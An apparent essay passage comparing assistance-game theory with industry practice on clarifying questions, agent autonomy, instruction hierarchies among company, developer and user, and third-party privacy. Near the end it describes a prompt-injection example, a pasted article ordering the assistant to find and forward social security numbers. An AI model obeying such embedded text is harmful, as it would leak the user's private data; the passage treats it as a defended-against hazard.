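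Companies have commercial reasons to keep questions rare. OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) as delivering what users ask for "with less back and forth". Two months earlier, it had shortened the default thinking time of the earlier GPT-5.2 because users preferred faster responses. For developers who want a more persistent agent, OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes a sample instruction telling the agent not to ask people to confirm its assumptions, but to choose the most reasonable one, proceed, and document it afterwards. The guide also advises developers to make an agent more likely to ask before a payment than before a search. Developers who follow this advice set by hand the thresholds for asking that an assistance game would derive from the rewards.

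Anthropic encourages other developers to train models to ask clarifying questions, but it also reports success in reducing how much its own assistant relies on human input. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic employees doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them.

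Some ways of consulting the user interrupt the work less. GPT-5.4 can show a plan at the start and keep working, so a user who agrees with the plan doesn't have to respond. An agent could also ask only before actions that it can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about once every 125 actions, which is still about four times in a task of 500 actions.

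The dislike of needless questions is a weak argument against training on hidden goals, because in the photograph study the trained assistant asked people fewer questions. If the training works with real users, a company that sells autonomous assistants should value one that skips needless questions.

### More than one person to satisfy

The basic assistance game has one human with one goal, but a shop's chatbot answers to the company that trained the model, the business that built the chatbot, and the customer. OpenAI's "chain of command" puts its own fixed rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic similarly expects Claude to trust operators, the businesses that build on it, more than users by default.

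In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to bring up competitors, and a customer asks to buy a competitor's product. Suppose that a helpful answer about the competitor benefits the customer by 10 and harms the shop by 6. An assistant that maximised a weighted average of the two effects would give the answer if the shop's weight were below 62.5% and withhold it otherwise. The theory doesn't specify that weight or a common scale for the two numbers. Ranking the instructions avoids both problems, because the assistant follows the developer's instruction, here the shop's, unless a higher rule forbids it.

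The ranking doesn't help when the developer has given no relevant instruction. The model then has to infer what the developer would have wanted. For example, if a user of a recipe app asks for sports news, OpenAI wants the model to steer the conversation back to food. A clarifying question is of little use here, because the developer isn't in the conversation to answer it. In some products, there is no user to ask either. OpenAI notes that a model reached through its API can't tell whether there is a user separate from the developer.

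Having several principals also weakens an important result of the 2016 proposal, that a human who shares the robot's reward needs no extra incentive to teach it. If the shop and the customer want different things, each can gain by misleading the assistant. For example, a customer has a reason to exaggerate her needs if she knows that the assistant weighs them against the shop's.

The assistant may not know whose words it is reading. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with an instruction to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. In an assistance game, the robot can tell which actions are the human's. An assistant that took the pasted instruction as evidence about the user's goal would become less accurate about what she wants. OpenAI therefore gives quoted text, web pages and the output of tools no authority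 by default. Here, the assistant should write the summary she wanted and ask about the instruction before doing anything else.

People other than the user also have interests, but they don't give the assistant instructions. Clubic describes a user who has privately told the assistant that she is pregnant and wants to email colleagues about changing restaurants. The email should mention only dietary restrictions. Likewise, if another user's friend, Leo, has recently stopped drinking, the assistant can plan a birthday with ramen and mini-golf, but the invitation must not mention his sobriety. In the basic assistance game, Leo's privacy would count only as far as the user cared about it.
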